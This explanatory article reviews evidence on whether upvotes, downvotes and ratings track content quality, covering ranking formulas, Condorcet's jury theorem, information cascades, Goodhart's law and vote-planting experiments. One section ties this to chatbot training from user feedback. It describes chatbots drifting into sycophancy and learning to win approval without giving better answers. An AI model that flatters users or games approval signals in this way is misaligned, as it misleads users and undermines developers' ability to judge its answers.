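# Do votes improve online content? The evidence on upvotes, downvotes and ratings, and what it means for training AI on user feedback

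## What votes do on a platform and how quality is measured

A vote is a one-click judgement by a user on a piece of content, such as an upvote or downvote on Reddit or a like or dislike on YouTube. Discussion forums, question-and-answer sites, video platforms and news comment sections collect millions of votes, mostly in the hope that good posts will rise and that authors will learn from the response. The makers of AI chatbots now put similar thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. The evidence conflicts on whether votes improve what people read, partly because platforms use votes for several purposes at once and partly because researchers have measured quality in quite different ways.

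### Three jobs for one click

The most visible use of votes is to sort content for readers. A reader with five minutes can't get through three hundred comments, so the site puts the ones that earlier readers liked at the top. The company behind the programming site Stack Overflow asks users of Stack Internal, its question-and-answer software for workplaces, to upvote clear, useful posts that show research effort, so that colleagues can find them.

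Authors also learn from votes what the community wants. They see the number under each post and, on many sites, a running public total. Reddit calls this total karma, and *Tuning the tension*, a University of Michigan news item about a study of Reddit users, describes it as a function of the scores of a user's combined posts. On Stack Internal, the equivalent total is called reputation and unlocks privileges. Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014), in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, connected learning from votes to operant conditioning, the principle from behavioural psychology that rewards encourage a behaviour and punishments discourage it. If upvotes work as rewards and downvotes as punishments, authors should write better over time, and those who collect downvotes should either improve or post less.

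Out of users' sight, votes are one of many signals used by the recommender, the algorithm that chooses and orders what each user sees. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes how X, formerly Twitter, relies on engagement, meaning behaviour that a platform can count, such as replies, reposts and time spent reading. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that in August 2026 X published more of its ranking code, including the parameters that weight the different signals. That year X also tested a downvote button on replies, almost purely as an input to the recommender. According to Social Media Today's *X adds comment downvotes to improve algorithmic ranking*, these downvotes give the algorithm information about what a particular user would prefer not to see, and do not reduce a reply's count of likes.

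A vote can do one of these jobs well and another badly, and a platform can switch one off while keeping the rest. YouTube (2021) did so when it hid the public dislike count but kept the button. Creators could still look up their exact counts, and viewers could still dislike a video to tune their own recommendations. But viewers could no longer see the count, which some had told the company they used to decide whether to watch. Bluesky's *Progress Update* (2025) announced a trial of private dislikes, meant mainly to personalise feeds. Such dislikes may help a recommender, but they cannot teach an author who never sees them. The Michigan researchers point out that the jobs can also conflict, because downvotes that help an algorithm detect what users like can deter people from posting unpopular opinions.

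### From votes to a ranking

To sort posts, a site has to turn each post's votes into a single number. A post with *U* upvotes and *D* downvotes has *n* = *U* + *D* total votes.

The upvote count, *U*, leaves out downvotes, so a post with 10 upvotes and no downvotes ties with one that has 10 upvotes and 20 downvotes. The score, *U* − *D*, accounts for both, and Stack Overflow sorted answers by it by default when the company published *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009). But the score favours items that get more traffic. Miller's *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* (2009) compares an item with 600 positive and 400 negative ratings, which has a score of 200, with one that has 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative, which has a score of 1,000. The second item ranks higher, although a smaller proportion of its raters liked it.

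The upvote share, *U*/*n*, removes the effect of traffic, but luck can distort it when an item has few votes. An item with 2 upvotes and no downvotes has a share of 1, higher than one with 100 upvotes and 1 downvote. An item with 4 upvotes and 1 downvote has a share of 0.8, the same as one with 40 upvotes and 10 downvotes, though five votes are much weaker evidence than fifty.

Miller's remedy came from a 1927 paper by the statistician Edwin B. Wilson. The idea is to treat the votes so far as a sample, like an opinion poll, from the votes that a post would receive if everyone saw it and voted. The sample is compatible with a range of true upvote shares, known as a confidence interval, and the site ranks posts by the bottom of that range:

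$$
\text{lower bound} = \frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + \dfrac{z^2}{4n}}{n}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}
$$

Here *p̂* is the observed upvote share and *z* sets the level of caution. Setting *z* = 1.96 gives a two-sided 95% interval, so the true share should fall below the lower end only about 2.5% of the time. The formula first pulls the share towards one half, as if the post had started with about four extra votes, split evenly between up and down. It then subtracts a margin of error that shrinks as votes accumulate.

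For 4 up and 1 down, the pull towards one half brings 0.8 down to 0.67, and the margin is 0.29, which leaves a lower bound of about 0.38. For 40 up and 10 down, the adjusted share is 0.78 and the margin only 0.11, which leaves about 0.67. The tie is gone. The four measures compare as follows on these posts and a few others:

| Votes | Upvote count | Score | Upvote share | Wilson lower bound (95%) |
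|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 up, 1 down | 4 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 40 up, 10 down | 40 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 2 up, 0 down | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| 100 up, 1 down | 100 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 600 up, 400 down | 600 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 5,500 up, 4,500 down | 5,500 | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 10 up, 1 down | 10 | 9 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 40 up, 20 down | 40 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

Reddit adopted the method for comments in 2009. Randall Munroe, the cartoonist behind xkcd, explained on Reddit's blog why a comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote might deserve a place above one with 40 and 20. He added that ranking mistakes tend to correct themselves, because a comment near the top soon attracts more votes. Stack Overflow considered the method but hesitated. Its questions rarely drew more than thirty answers, it capped each user at thirty votes a day, and it deducted reputation from users who downvoted,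 so downvotes were probably scarcer than on Reddit. Another concern was that readers might be puzzled to see a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one.

The Wilson bound corrects only for the luck of a small sample. It assumes that voters judge independently and are a fair sample of readers, and both assumptions are doubtful. Voters who can see earlier votes may follow those instead of their own judgement, which researchers call herding. Many readers never vote. On the four news sites that Cheng and colleagues studied, about half of the comments received no vote, and only a tenth received ten or more. Miller himself noted that people who find something mediocre often don't bother to rate it, and suggested that positive ratings per page view might be more informative. X limited its reply downvote to paying subscribers, roughly 1% of its users, to keep out bots and mass downvoting,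 so the voters there were not a fair sample either. Theoretical models of when vote counts should track quality depend heavily on assumptions of this kind.

Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit, has developers who object that the Wilson method ignores when a comment was posted, so early comments collect the upvotes and later ones stay at the bottom, where few people see them. Reddit's older open-source code handled time separately, in a "hot" ranking based on the logarithm of the score. mitodl's *Sorting*, a note for developers, explains that an item needs ten times the score to stay above one posted 12.5 hours later. An item 25 hours older therefore needs a hundred times the score.

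The best measure for sorting comments may not be the best measure of how authors feel about their votes. Cheng and colleagues asked 66 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, how they would feel if their own comment received various mixtures of up to 20 upvotes and 20 downvotes. Upvote share explained 92% of the variation in the average answers, the score 88%, and the upvote count only 41%. Adding votes while keeping the share constant hardly changed the answers. These results suggest that an author with 4 upvotes and 1 downvote should feel about as well rewarded as one with 16 and 4, even though the Wilson bound is 0.38 for the first comment and 0.58 for the second. Upvote share is therefore a reasonable measure of reward in a study of what authors learn, but these results don't show whether it is also a reasonable measure of the quality of what they write.

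### Five measures of quality

Studies of voting have used at least five measures of quality, and each leaves something out.

The easiest measure to collect is the upvote share of an author's later posts, because the data already exist. Cheng and colleagues had about 140 million votes on 42 million comments from CNN, the political site Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop. Upvote shares need some adjustment because voting customs differ between sites. Among CNN comments with at least ten votes, the bottom quarter had upvote shares of 0.73 or less. At Breitbart the cut-off was 0.96, so a comment with 95% upvotes still counted as badly received. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), a study that compares the preferences of AI systems with the votes of real users, adjusts for differences in audience by ranking each answer only against other answers to the same question.

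No adjustment can show why someone voted, though. When X users downvote a reply, a menu offers five options, including "not interested in this post", "incorrect or misleading" and "spam". A downvote without such a menu may mean any of these, or just disagreement.

Outside readers can supply labels that do not depend on the community. Cheng and colleagues had ten paid workers read each of 171 comments, without any information about the author, and mark it "good" if a user would want to read it or if it contributed to the discussion. This kept the author's reputation from influencing the labels, and upvote share matched them poorly. But outsiders may lack knowledge that community members have, so a terse reply that solves a programmer's problem can look worthless to someone who does not program. People may also want to read a comment that is false, so a "good" label does not show that a comment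 is accurate.

Effort is easier to measure. For every author on a site, researchers can record the length of a post or the time and editing that went into it, and these measures don't depend on the post's popularity. But a longer post isn't necessarily a better one. An author who learns that long answers get upvotes can pad them, and the padding will register as an improvement.

Researchers usually measure accuracy, meaning whether the content is true, against professional fact-checkers' verdicts. These verdicts are independent of the votes, so they are useful for testing whether voters can tell truth from falsehood. But they cover only part of what people post, since jokes, advice and expressions of taste have no verdict, and they don't measure whether a true comment is relevant or polite.

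The remaining measure is users' own judgement, given some time after the click. What people say they want can differ sharply from what they respond to. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared feeds that young adults put together according to their stated preferences with a feed designed to maximise engagement. The young adults' feeds differed from the engagement feed even more than a random feed did. The X study that Stanford HAI describes surveyed 715 users about their personal values and found that posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into the "For You" feed. Both studies concern general preferences and values, so a closer test would ask people, some time after reading a particular post, whether they were glad to have seen it. Even that has limits, since people may describe the reader they would like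 to be, and someone who was glad to read a false story may never find out that it was false.

### Why votes cannot vouch for themselves

Suppose a site introduces voting, and the average upvote share of its posts rises over the next year. Authors may be writing better, they may have learned to write whatever pleases voters (in a partisan community, this could be insults aimed at the other party), or voters may be upvoting familiar names out of habit. Any of these would raise upvote share. Using votes to measure whether votes improve quality is circular because the people whose approval authors seek also judge whether the posts have improved, so votes can't be used to detect that voters are rewarding the wrong thing.

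Cheng and colleagues partly avoided this circularity. They trained a statistical model on half of a site's comments to predict a comment's upvote share from its words alone, then applied it to the other half. Because the model has no information about who wrote a comment, a drop in its prediction must reflect a change in the text rather than in the author's reputation. But the measure still depends on votes, since the model was trained to predict them. If a site's readers like sarcasm, sarcastic phrasing will get a high prediction. The few labels from outside readers are therefore important, because they are the only part of the design that could show that the voters were wrong.

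The circularity is harmless if the question is only whether authors adapt to their audience, since later upvote share is the right measure of that. It becomes a problem when a researcher or platform treats adaptation as improvement.

### The same signal in chatbot training

A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer resembles an upvote on a post in that it is a single click, comes without explanation, and is given only by people who choose to vote. But usually only the person who asked sees the answer, so there is no public count to influence the vote and no other votes that might cancel out one person's error. The larger difference is that a developer can use the clicks to change the chatbot itself, while a human author can ignore a downvote. If users reward the wrong thing, that change can carry the error into the chatbot's later answers to everyone.

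The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Typically, developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. People cannot grade every answer that training requires, so the developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict human approval. In a common version the reward model assigns each answer a number *r*, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

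$$
P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}
$$

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, while an answer whose reward is 2 higher has about an 88% chance of being preferred. The developers then adjust the chatbot over many rounds so that its answers earn higher predicted rewards. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users can provide another signal. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on these ratings in an April 2025 update. The company also looks at them in its A/B tests, live trials in which users randomly get one of two versions of a product.

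Developers want accurate and helpful answers but cannot measure those qualities directly, so they use people's approval as a proxy, or measurable stand-in. A reward model is one step further removed, because it predicts that approval. If people tend to approve of flattery, a chatbot trained this way can drift into sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the cost of accuracy or good advice. A developer who trains a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then judges the new version by how many thumbs-up it gets, will pass a more flattering model. This is a practical form of the circularity in the forum studies. OpenAI also considers side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in its trials, but these too record what users like.

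## Theory: when a count of votes should track quality

Votes can fail as a proxy for quality because voters are wrong, because they copy one another, or because authors who know what earns votes start writing to get them. Political theorists, economists and psychologists have modelled each of these problems, often without online forums in mind. The models are simple enough to work through with numbers, and in several of them a small problem is enough to make a large vote count a poor measure of quality.

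### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest and most optimistic result is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that each voter has the same probability of picking the correct answer, that this probability is above one half, and that voters' errors are independent, so learning that one voter was wrong gives no clue about the others. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

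Take a forum where readers upvote a programming answer if they think it works and downvote it if they think it doesn't. With 101 voters, a working answer ends up with a positive score if at least 51 of them judge it correctly, which has probability

$$
P(\text{majority correct}) = \sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k} p^k (1-p)^{101-k}
$$

This comes to about 84% at *p* = 0.55 and about 16% at *p* = 0.45. In a large group, individual errors mostly cancel out, but a small shared tendency toward the right or the wrong answer adds up.

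Independence is probably the hardest assumption to satisfy. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that even a secret ballot does not guarantee it, because people who have never met may have read the same misleading report or learned the same outdated method. Suppose that the available evidence is sound on three-quarters of posts, where each voter is right 60% of the time, and misleading on the rest, where each voter is right only 40% of the time. Each voter is still right 55% of the time overall. But adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong wherever the evidence is misleading, so even an enormous crowd will be right on only 75% of posts.

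A prominent member whom others copy can do more damage than that. In a classic model of dependent voting, each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise judges alone. If the leader is right 55% of the time, and the other voters are equally accurate when judging alone but each copy the leader one time in five, each of them will be right 64% of the time when the leader is right and 44% of the time when the leader is wrong. The majority in a very large crowd will therefore match the leader's verdict and be right no more often than the leader alone.

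| Voters | Independent, 55% right | Independent, 45% right | Evidence misleads on a quarter of posts | One in five copies a leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 63% | 37% | 63% | 60% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 74% | 59% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 75% | 55% |

In the last column a larger crowd does worse, because a small group is erratic enough to overrule a mistaken leader now and then.

Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates the opinion-leader model into standard correlation measures, which makes it easier to compare with other models of dependent voting. In the example above, the correlation between whether one follower is right and whether another is right is only 0.04, small enough for a researcher to dismiss. In the misleading-evidence example it is 0.03. Yet a huge crowd is right 55% of the time in the first example and 75% in the second. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*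 (2026) credits Kaniovski with the general point that the same pairwise correlations can go with very different majority accuracies. The strength of the correlation between votes is therefore not enough to establish how far to trust the majority.

Bigger crowds can also judge worse because the extra voters know less. Eleven specialists who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 92% of the time. If 1,001 readers from a general audience vote instead, each right 51% of the time, the majority is correct only about 74% of the time. Ordinary upvotes and downvotes all count the same, but a site could give more weight to voters with a good record. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that the theorem's conditions are, a priori, highly unlikely to hold unless votes are weighted in some way that tracks competence.

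Votes from independent, well-informed people will not reliably track quality if the voters are answering a different question. The theorem applies only when one answer is correct whatever the voters think. "Does this code run?" has a correct answer, but "Is this comment good?" may not, and many voters probably read it as "Do I agree?" Suppose a comment makes a true claim that 60% of voters find unwelcome, and everyone votes by agreement. Each voter then has a 40% chance of upvoting, so with 101 voters the comment gets a positive score about 2% of the time. A false claim that the same 60% welcomed would get a positive score about 98% of the time. More votes would measure the size of the two camps more precisely but would not make the score a better guide to accuracy.

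### Information cascades

The followers in the opinion-leader model copy mechanically. But *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that copying can stop the count from tracking quality even when it is sensible for each voter. The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently reported a similar result the same year.

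In a forum version of their model, a post is equally likely to be good or bad, and readers vote on it one at a time. Each reader forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time. Readers can see every earlier vote, but not the impressions behind them, and each upvotes if the post seems more likely to be good than bad. If the evidence seems evenly balanced, the reader follows their own impression.

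The first voter votes on their own impression of the post. The second does too, since a contrary impression would exactly offset the first vote. The first two votes therefore reveal two impressions. Suppose both are upvotes. A third reader who privately thinks the post is bad has two favourable impressions to set against one unfavourable one, and upvotes anyway. The fourth reader can work out that the third would have upvoted regardless, so they learn nothing from that vote and are in the same position as the third, as is every later reader. Economists call this an information cascade. Each person in it acts on what others did, regardless of their own information, so that information never reaches the people who come later.

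If the opening two votes disagree, they cancel out and the process starts again. All that matters in this model is the score, and a lead of two in either direction starts a cascade. The chance that a pair of voters are both right is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, the chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the other 0.42 of the time they split and the next pair begins afresh. The probability that the eventual cascade is wrong is therefore

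$$
P(\text{wrong cascade}) = \frac{0.09}{0.49 + 0.09} = \frac{0.09}{0.58} \approx 0.16
$$

There is only about a 1% chance that ten people will vote without starting a cascade. Once a cascade starts, further votes add no information, so the chance of error stays at 16% however many people vote. If 101 equally good judges voted without seeing each other's votes, their majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

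The Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of upvote share that some sites use to rank posts, does not correct for cascades. With no downvotes, it is 0.34 for a post with two upvotes and 0.996 for a post with a thousand. If the thousand upvotes came from a cascade, the two posts have equal evidence of quality, because only two of the thousand reflect the voter's own judgement.

How often cascades go wrong depends on details that are hard to observe. In the 1992 paper, undecided voters toss a coin instead of following their own impression, and the chance of a wrong cascade is then about 25%. The second of two upvotes may be a coin toss, so later readers unknowingly follow weaker evidence. Voters who stubbornly trust their own impressions help everyone else, because their votes carry information. Voting order also matters. If the first voter is known to be even slightly better informed than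 the rest, everyone should follow that vote, and the crowd will be wrong nearly 30% of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) mentions an old safeguard used in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, where judges voted from least to most senior.

Cascades are fragile, though. Readers who understand the situation know that even a thousand upvotes in a cascade reflect only two private impressions. If someone posts a rebuttal as convincing as one more private impression, the next reader who dislikes the post has two impressions on each side, follows their own, and downvotes. Real forums also have readers with much better information than a 70% hunch. Someone who has run the code and seen it crash will downvote it whatever the score. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that if arbitrarily strong private evidence can turn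 up, the crowd eventually settles on the right answer, although this may take a very long time.

The model omits two features of real sites that probably have opposite effects on how well votes track quality. Forum readers can choose not to vote, so people with no real opinion may abstain, which would make the count more informative. But most sites also move low-scoring posts out of sight, so a good post that gets two unlucky downvotes may never reach the reader who would have broken the cascade. Experimenters have planted false votes to measure how readily actual voters follow earlier ones.

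### Authors who want rewards

So far the posts have been fixed and only the voters have made choices. Authors also respond to votes, and psychologists and economists make different assumptions about how they do so.

The simplest prediction comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner's theory of operant conditioning, in which rewards encourage a behaviour and punishments discourage it. The theory predicts that authors will write fewer posts of the kind that got them downvotes, even if they don't understand why those posts did badly and aren't trying to improve.

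It is hard to know what a downvote punishes. It may discourage a rude tone, posting on that topic, or posting at all, and a site might lose an author who would have improved. The conditioning prediction also depends on downvotes being unpleasant, but someone who posts to provoke people may welcome downvotes and angry replies. Cheng and colleagues tested the prediction on their four news sites, partly because it is so often taken for granted.

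Game theorists assume instead that authors weigh what they gain from a post against the effort of writing it. Ghosh's *Social Computing and User-generated Content* surveys a line of models that she began with Preston McAfee in 2011. Authors in these models want attention, and better posts take more effort. Each author decides whether to contribute and how good a post to write, knowing that the others are making the same calculation. If attention doesn't depend on quality, nobody gains by trying harder, so the site fills up with poor posts.

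The remedy in the 2011 model is to show each new post to a fixed number of viewers and remove it unless all of them approve. With ten viewers, a post that each viewer has a 0.99 probability of liking survives about 90% of the time. At a probability of 0.9 it survives 35% of the time, and at 0.5 about once in a thousand. Ghosh and McAfee proved that, with a suitable number of viewers, quality approaches the best possible as the audience grows, while the number of contributions keeps rising. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Rank-Order Mechanisms for User-Generated Content* (Ghosh and Hummel, 2014) found that displaying posts in order of their ratings can also work. As attention grows without limit, even the worst post that authors choose to write approaches the best possible quality. Dividing attention in proportion to positive ratings attracts more posts, but they are generally worse.

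Real audiences are limited, and a small example makes the incentives easier to see. Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025), in *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, analyse authors who compete for a fixed amount of reward. Quality runs from 0 to 1, and stands for the probability that a user who sees the item engages with it. Suppose that there are three authors, that a post of quality *q* costs *q* to produce, and that the top-ranked post gets the whole reward, worth 1. No single level of quality can be the stable choice for all three, because any one of them could win outright by doing very slightly better. They have to be unpredictable. Let *F*(*q*) be the probability that a given author produces quality below *q*. A post of quality *q* beats both rivals with probability *F*(*q*)², so that is also its expected reward. In equilibrium, where no author can gain by changing plans alone, competition pushes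 the expected reward down to the cost:

$$
F(q)^2 = q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad F(q) = \sqrt{q}
$$

Average quality is then 1/3, and the best of the three posts averages 0.6. If the top two posts split the reward equally, average quality is still 1/3, but the best post averages only 0.45. If all three authors get an equal share whatever they write, they all produce posts of quality 0.

Ranking therefore raises quality in this model, but only as far as the ranking is right. Suppose the votes put the three posts in the correct order half of the time and in a random order the other half, with the whole reward again going to the top post. The same calculation gives an average of 1/6 and a best post of 0.3, exactly half the earlier figures. Noise in the votes has weakened the authors' reason to try. (Noise isn't always harmful: Ghosh describes another model, of question-and-answer forums, in which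 a site can get the best outcome from a contest only if its rankings contain some error.)

If the number of authors competing for the same single reward rises to 100 and the ranking is accurate, average quality falls to 0.01, but the best post still averages about 0.50. A reader who looks only at the top of the page hardly notices the difference, but one who scrolls down does. Under these assumptions, a site can sort its posts well even when many of them are bad, and measuring the average post would misrepresent what people read.

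How a site should reward contributors depends on whether the reward is money or attention. A site can give all the money to the winner, but it can't do the same with attention. Most people who read the second answer have already read the first, so hiding the second doesn't give the first any more readers. *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry* (Ghosh and McAfee, 2012) builds this limit into its model and finds that, when a minimal contribution takes little effort, the site should display everything except the poorest contribution. Showing less would discourage people from contributing, and showing the poorest as well would reward them for making no effort.

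However, Ghosh and McAfee assume that the site can observe the order of quality perfectly, as did the earlier research on contests that they cite. This may be reasonable when one person sets a task and judges the entries, but for a public forum it ignores shared error and cascades. The models therefore support the claim that authors who want attention will work harder if votes rank posts by quality, but they can't establish that votes do so. Ghosh also notes that her models treat quality as a single dimension, whereas a post can be accurate and dull, or funny and false. None of the contests above allows an author to trade accuracy for entertainment, or the reverse.

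### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. A vote score may therefore be a decent guide to quality until authors start chasing it. A simple model separates the loss caused by sorting with an imperfect score from the loss caused by authors responding to that score.

Suppose each post's score is the sum of its quality and a bias. Quality is whatever the site's operators want, and bias is anything else that affects the score, such as good timing, a joke, or agreement with the local majority. Suppose also that the two are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. If the operators could see quality directly, the best of 100 posts would be about 2.5 standard deviations of quality above average. If they pick by score instead, the top score is about 3.5 of those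 standard deviations above average, because scores vary more than quality does. On average, half of that lead comes from quality, so the chosen post is about 1.8 standard deviations better than average. Sorting by score therefore gives about 70% of the benefit of sorting by quality, even though half of the variation in scores comes from bias.

This result depends on the bias having no extreme values. Suppose one post in a hundred also gets a huge boost unrelated to its quality, perhaps because a celebrity shares it. A batch of 100 then has a 63% chance of containing at least one such post, and if it does, a boosted post will come top. The expected quality of the winner drops from 1.8 to about 0.8.

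So far, the score has been a filter that the site uses to choose among existing posts. It becomes a target when authors write with the score in mind. Suppose one unit of effort can add either 1 point to a post's quality or 2 points to its bias, and both kinds of point count equally towards the score. An author who cares only about score then puts all their effort into bias. If every author does this with one unit of effort, every post's score rises by 2 and its quality stays the same.

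If everyone does this equally, the ranking doesn't change. The site can still pick a post 1.8 standard deviations above average, so a test of its sorting would show no problem. But average quality stays the same, when it would have risen by a full point if authors had put their effort into quality. Votes can therefore help a site find good posts while failing as a target for authors. Training a chatbot on users' reactions makes those reactions a target too, and some chatbots have learned to get good reactions without giving better answers.

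The filter itself works less well when the people gaming it are newcomers whose content has no other merit. *After One-Click Video* (2026) models a video platform that tests new uploads on a trial audience and promotes those that do well. If the amount of new content triples, and all of the additional content is mass-produced to just pass the test, only about 7% of the top pool is good. This is a toy model, and the result follows largely from assuming that producers can pass the test so reliably. But that assumption seems more plausible as the cost of producing content falls.

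Spending everything on bias is an extreme outcome, and it doesn't account for readers' ability to leave. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) study creators who compete for engagement and can invest in quality, in tricks such as clickbait, or in both. Users benefit from quality, dislike the tricks, and won't consume something that leaves them worse off overall, so a creator who wants to use more tricks has to add quality to keep the audience. Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality and tricks tend to rise together in equilibrium, and find the same pattern in a Twitter dataset.

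The effort example gives a similar result if we add the rule that readers leave when a post has more bias than quality. The author's best plan is now to put two-thirds of the effort into quality and one-third into bias, which produces 2/3 of a point of each. That is far better than no quality at all, but if bias harms readers as much as quality benefits them, they are no better off than if they had not read the post. In the full model, the outcome can be worse for users than random recommendations, which at least give creators no reason to compete on tricks.

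Making manipulation harder can lower quality. If a unit of effort produces only 1.5 points of bias, the author in the example produces 0.6 of a point each of bias and quality, so quality falls from 0.67 to 0.6. The author still gains from bias, but it now takes up more of the effort that could have gone into quality. The author gives up bias altogether only when a unit of effort produces less bias than quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove a similar result for their own model, in which the average quality of what users consume can fall as tricks require more effort. They suggest that a platform might therefore raise average quality by being more open about what its algorithm rewards, as X was when it published its ranking weights, even though this would also make the algorithm easier to game.

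## Experiments that planted votes

A comment with fifty upvotes may have earned them all, or a few early upvotes may have attracted the rest. Voting records can't show which happened, because a comment that readers like will collect upvotes both early and late. Experimenters can find out by adding a fake vote to some comments at random. Those comments should be no better on average than the others, so any later gap between the two groups should come from the fake vote.

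### One fake upvote or one fake downvote

*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, run on a social news site where users post links and comment on them. The paper does not name the site, for legal reasons, but Aral told MIT News that it worked much like Reddit. Over five months, the researchers randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments one fake upvote, one fake downvote or nothing.

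A fake upvote made the next person to see the comment 32% more likely to upvote it. For example, if 50 in every 1,000 viewers would have upvoted the comment without the fake vote, 66 would do so with it. Comments given a fake upvote ended up with scores 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to reach a very high score.

Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more downvotes, but also extra upvotes from users who seemed to think the comment had been treated unfairly, and the two cancelled out. The cascade model would not have predicted this asymmetry. If private impressions are right 70% of the time, one fake upvote raises a bad post's chance of a favourable cascade from 16% to 41%, and one fake downvote does equal damage to a good post. The sociologist Duncan Watts, who was not involved in the study, told MIT News that the asymmetry would make more sense if the site's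 users generally favoured positive votes. He did not know whether other sites would show the same pattern.

Part of the 25% increase may come from attention rather than herding. A fake upvote might draw more voters to a comment, and on a site where most votes are upvotes, more voters usually means a higher score. If 80% of votes are upvotes, a comment with 10 votes has an expected score of 6, and one with 12 votes has an expected score of 7.2, which is 20% higher even though nobody has changed their mind. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor explains that the team could check for this because they observed the same users many times. The fake votes brought out more voters, but they also changed the proportion of upvotes within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect came from people judging the comment differently.

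Fake upvotes led to herding on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT, fun or general news. It is unclear why business and economics differed, and the researchers did not claim to know. Users also responded differently to comments by friends and by enemies. Watts described the users who corrected fake downvotes as "friends" stepping in.

The site listed comments by date, so a fake upvote changed the number beside a comment without moving it up the page. On the many sites that sort by votes, an early upvote can also bring a comment more readers.

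### The same test on Reddit

Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, planted votes on Reddit, where votes do affect position. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program picked the newest post on the site every two minutes and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later the program recorded the post's score, and the researchers subtracted the planted vote. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, added a parallel experiment on comments. The average changes in final score were as follows:

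| Experiment | Items | Did votes affect position? | Planted upvote | Planted downvote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues | 101,281 comments | No | +25% | Little change |
| Glenski and colleagues | 93,019 Reddit posts | Yes | +11% | −5% |
| Glenski and Weninger | 96,486 Reddit comments | Yes | No significant change | −37% |

These averages are a poor guide to the typical post. At least half of the Reddit posts finished with a score of 2 or less, and a planted upvote left the median unchanged. Most of the gain went to a few very successful posts, and a planted upvote made a post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. Suppose, for example, that 1% of posts reach 2,000 and the rest stay at 2. If that chance rises by 24.6%, to about 1.25%, the average score goes up by 22%, but only about one post in 400 gets a higher score.

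The comment results are less reliable than the post results. The program was supposed to choose each treatment equally often, so the three groups of comments should have differed in size by a few hundred at most. But 35,704 comments had a planted upvote and only 28,952 had no planted vote, a gap far too large to be chance. The three groups of posts were almost equal in size. If comments went missing for reasons connected with their treatment, the comment groups may not have been comparable.

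If the 37% drop is real, Reddit's layout may explain why other users did not correct the downvotes. On the site that Muchnik and colleagues studied, a downvoted comment stayed in place, so sympathetic readers could still find it. Reddit shows only 200 comments by default, so in a long thread a single downvote may push a comment out of sight before anyone can offset it with an upvote. Glenski and Weninger think this is the probable cause, but they did not record where each comment appeared, so they could not test it. Reddit also has few friendships between users, which may have removed another source of corrections.

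A planted upvote on a comment no longer had a clear effect if it came an hour after the comment appeared. On posts, however, a vote at the end of the first hour had almost as much effect as an immediate one.

### Running the same market eight times

A planted vote changes how well one item does. To find out how herding affects a whole ranking, a researcher would ideally restart the same site several times and see whether the same items won. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, using a website called Music Lab where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

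The site had 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers and young adults. It randomly assigned a fifth of them to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest equally among eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so the worlds could differ only because of chance and how later participants responded to it.

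Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. The first time, each participant saw the songs in a random order, so the worlds differed from the independent group only in showing download counts. The second time, the worlds listed songs from most to least downloaded, while the independent group still saw a random order.

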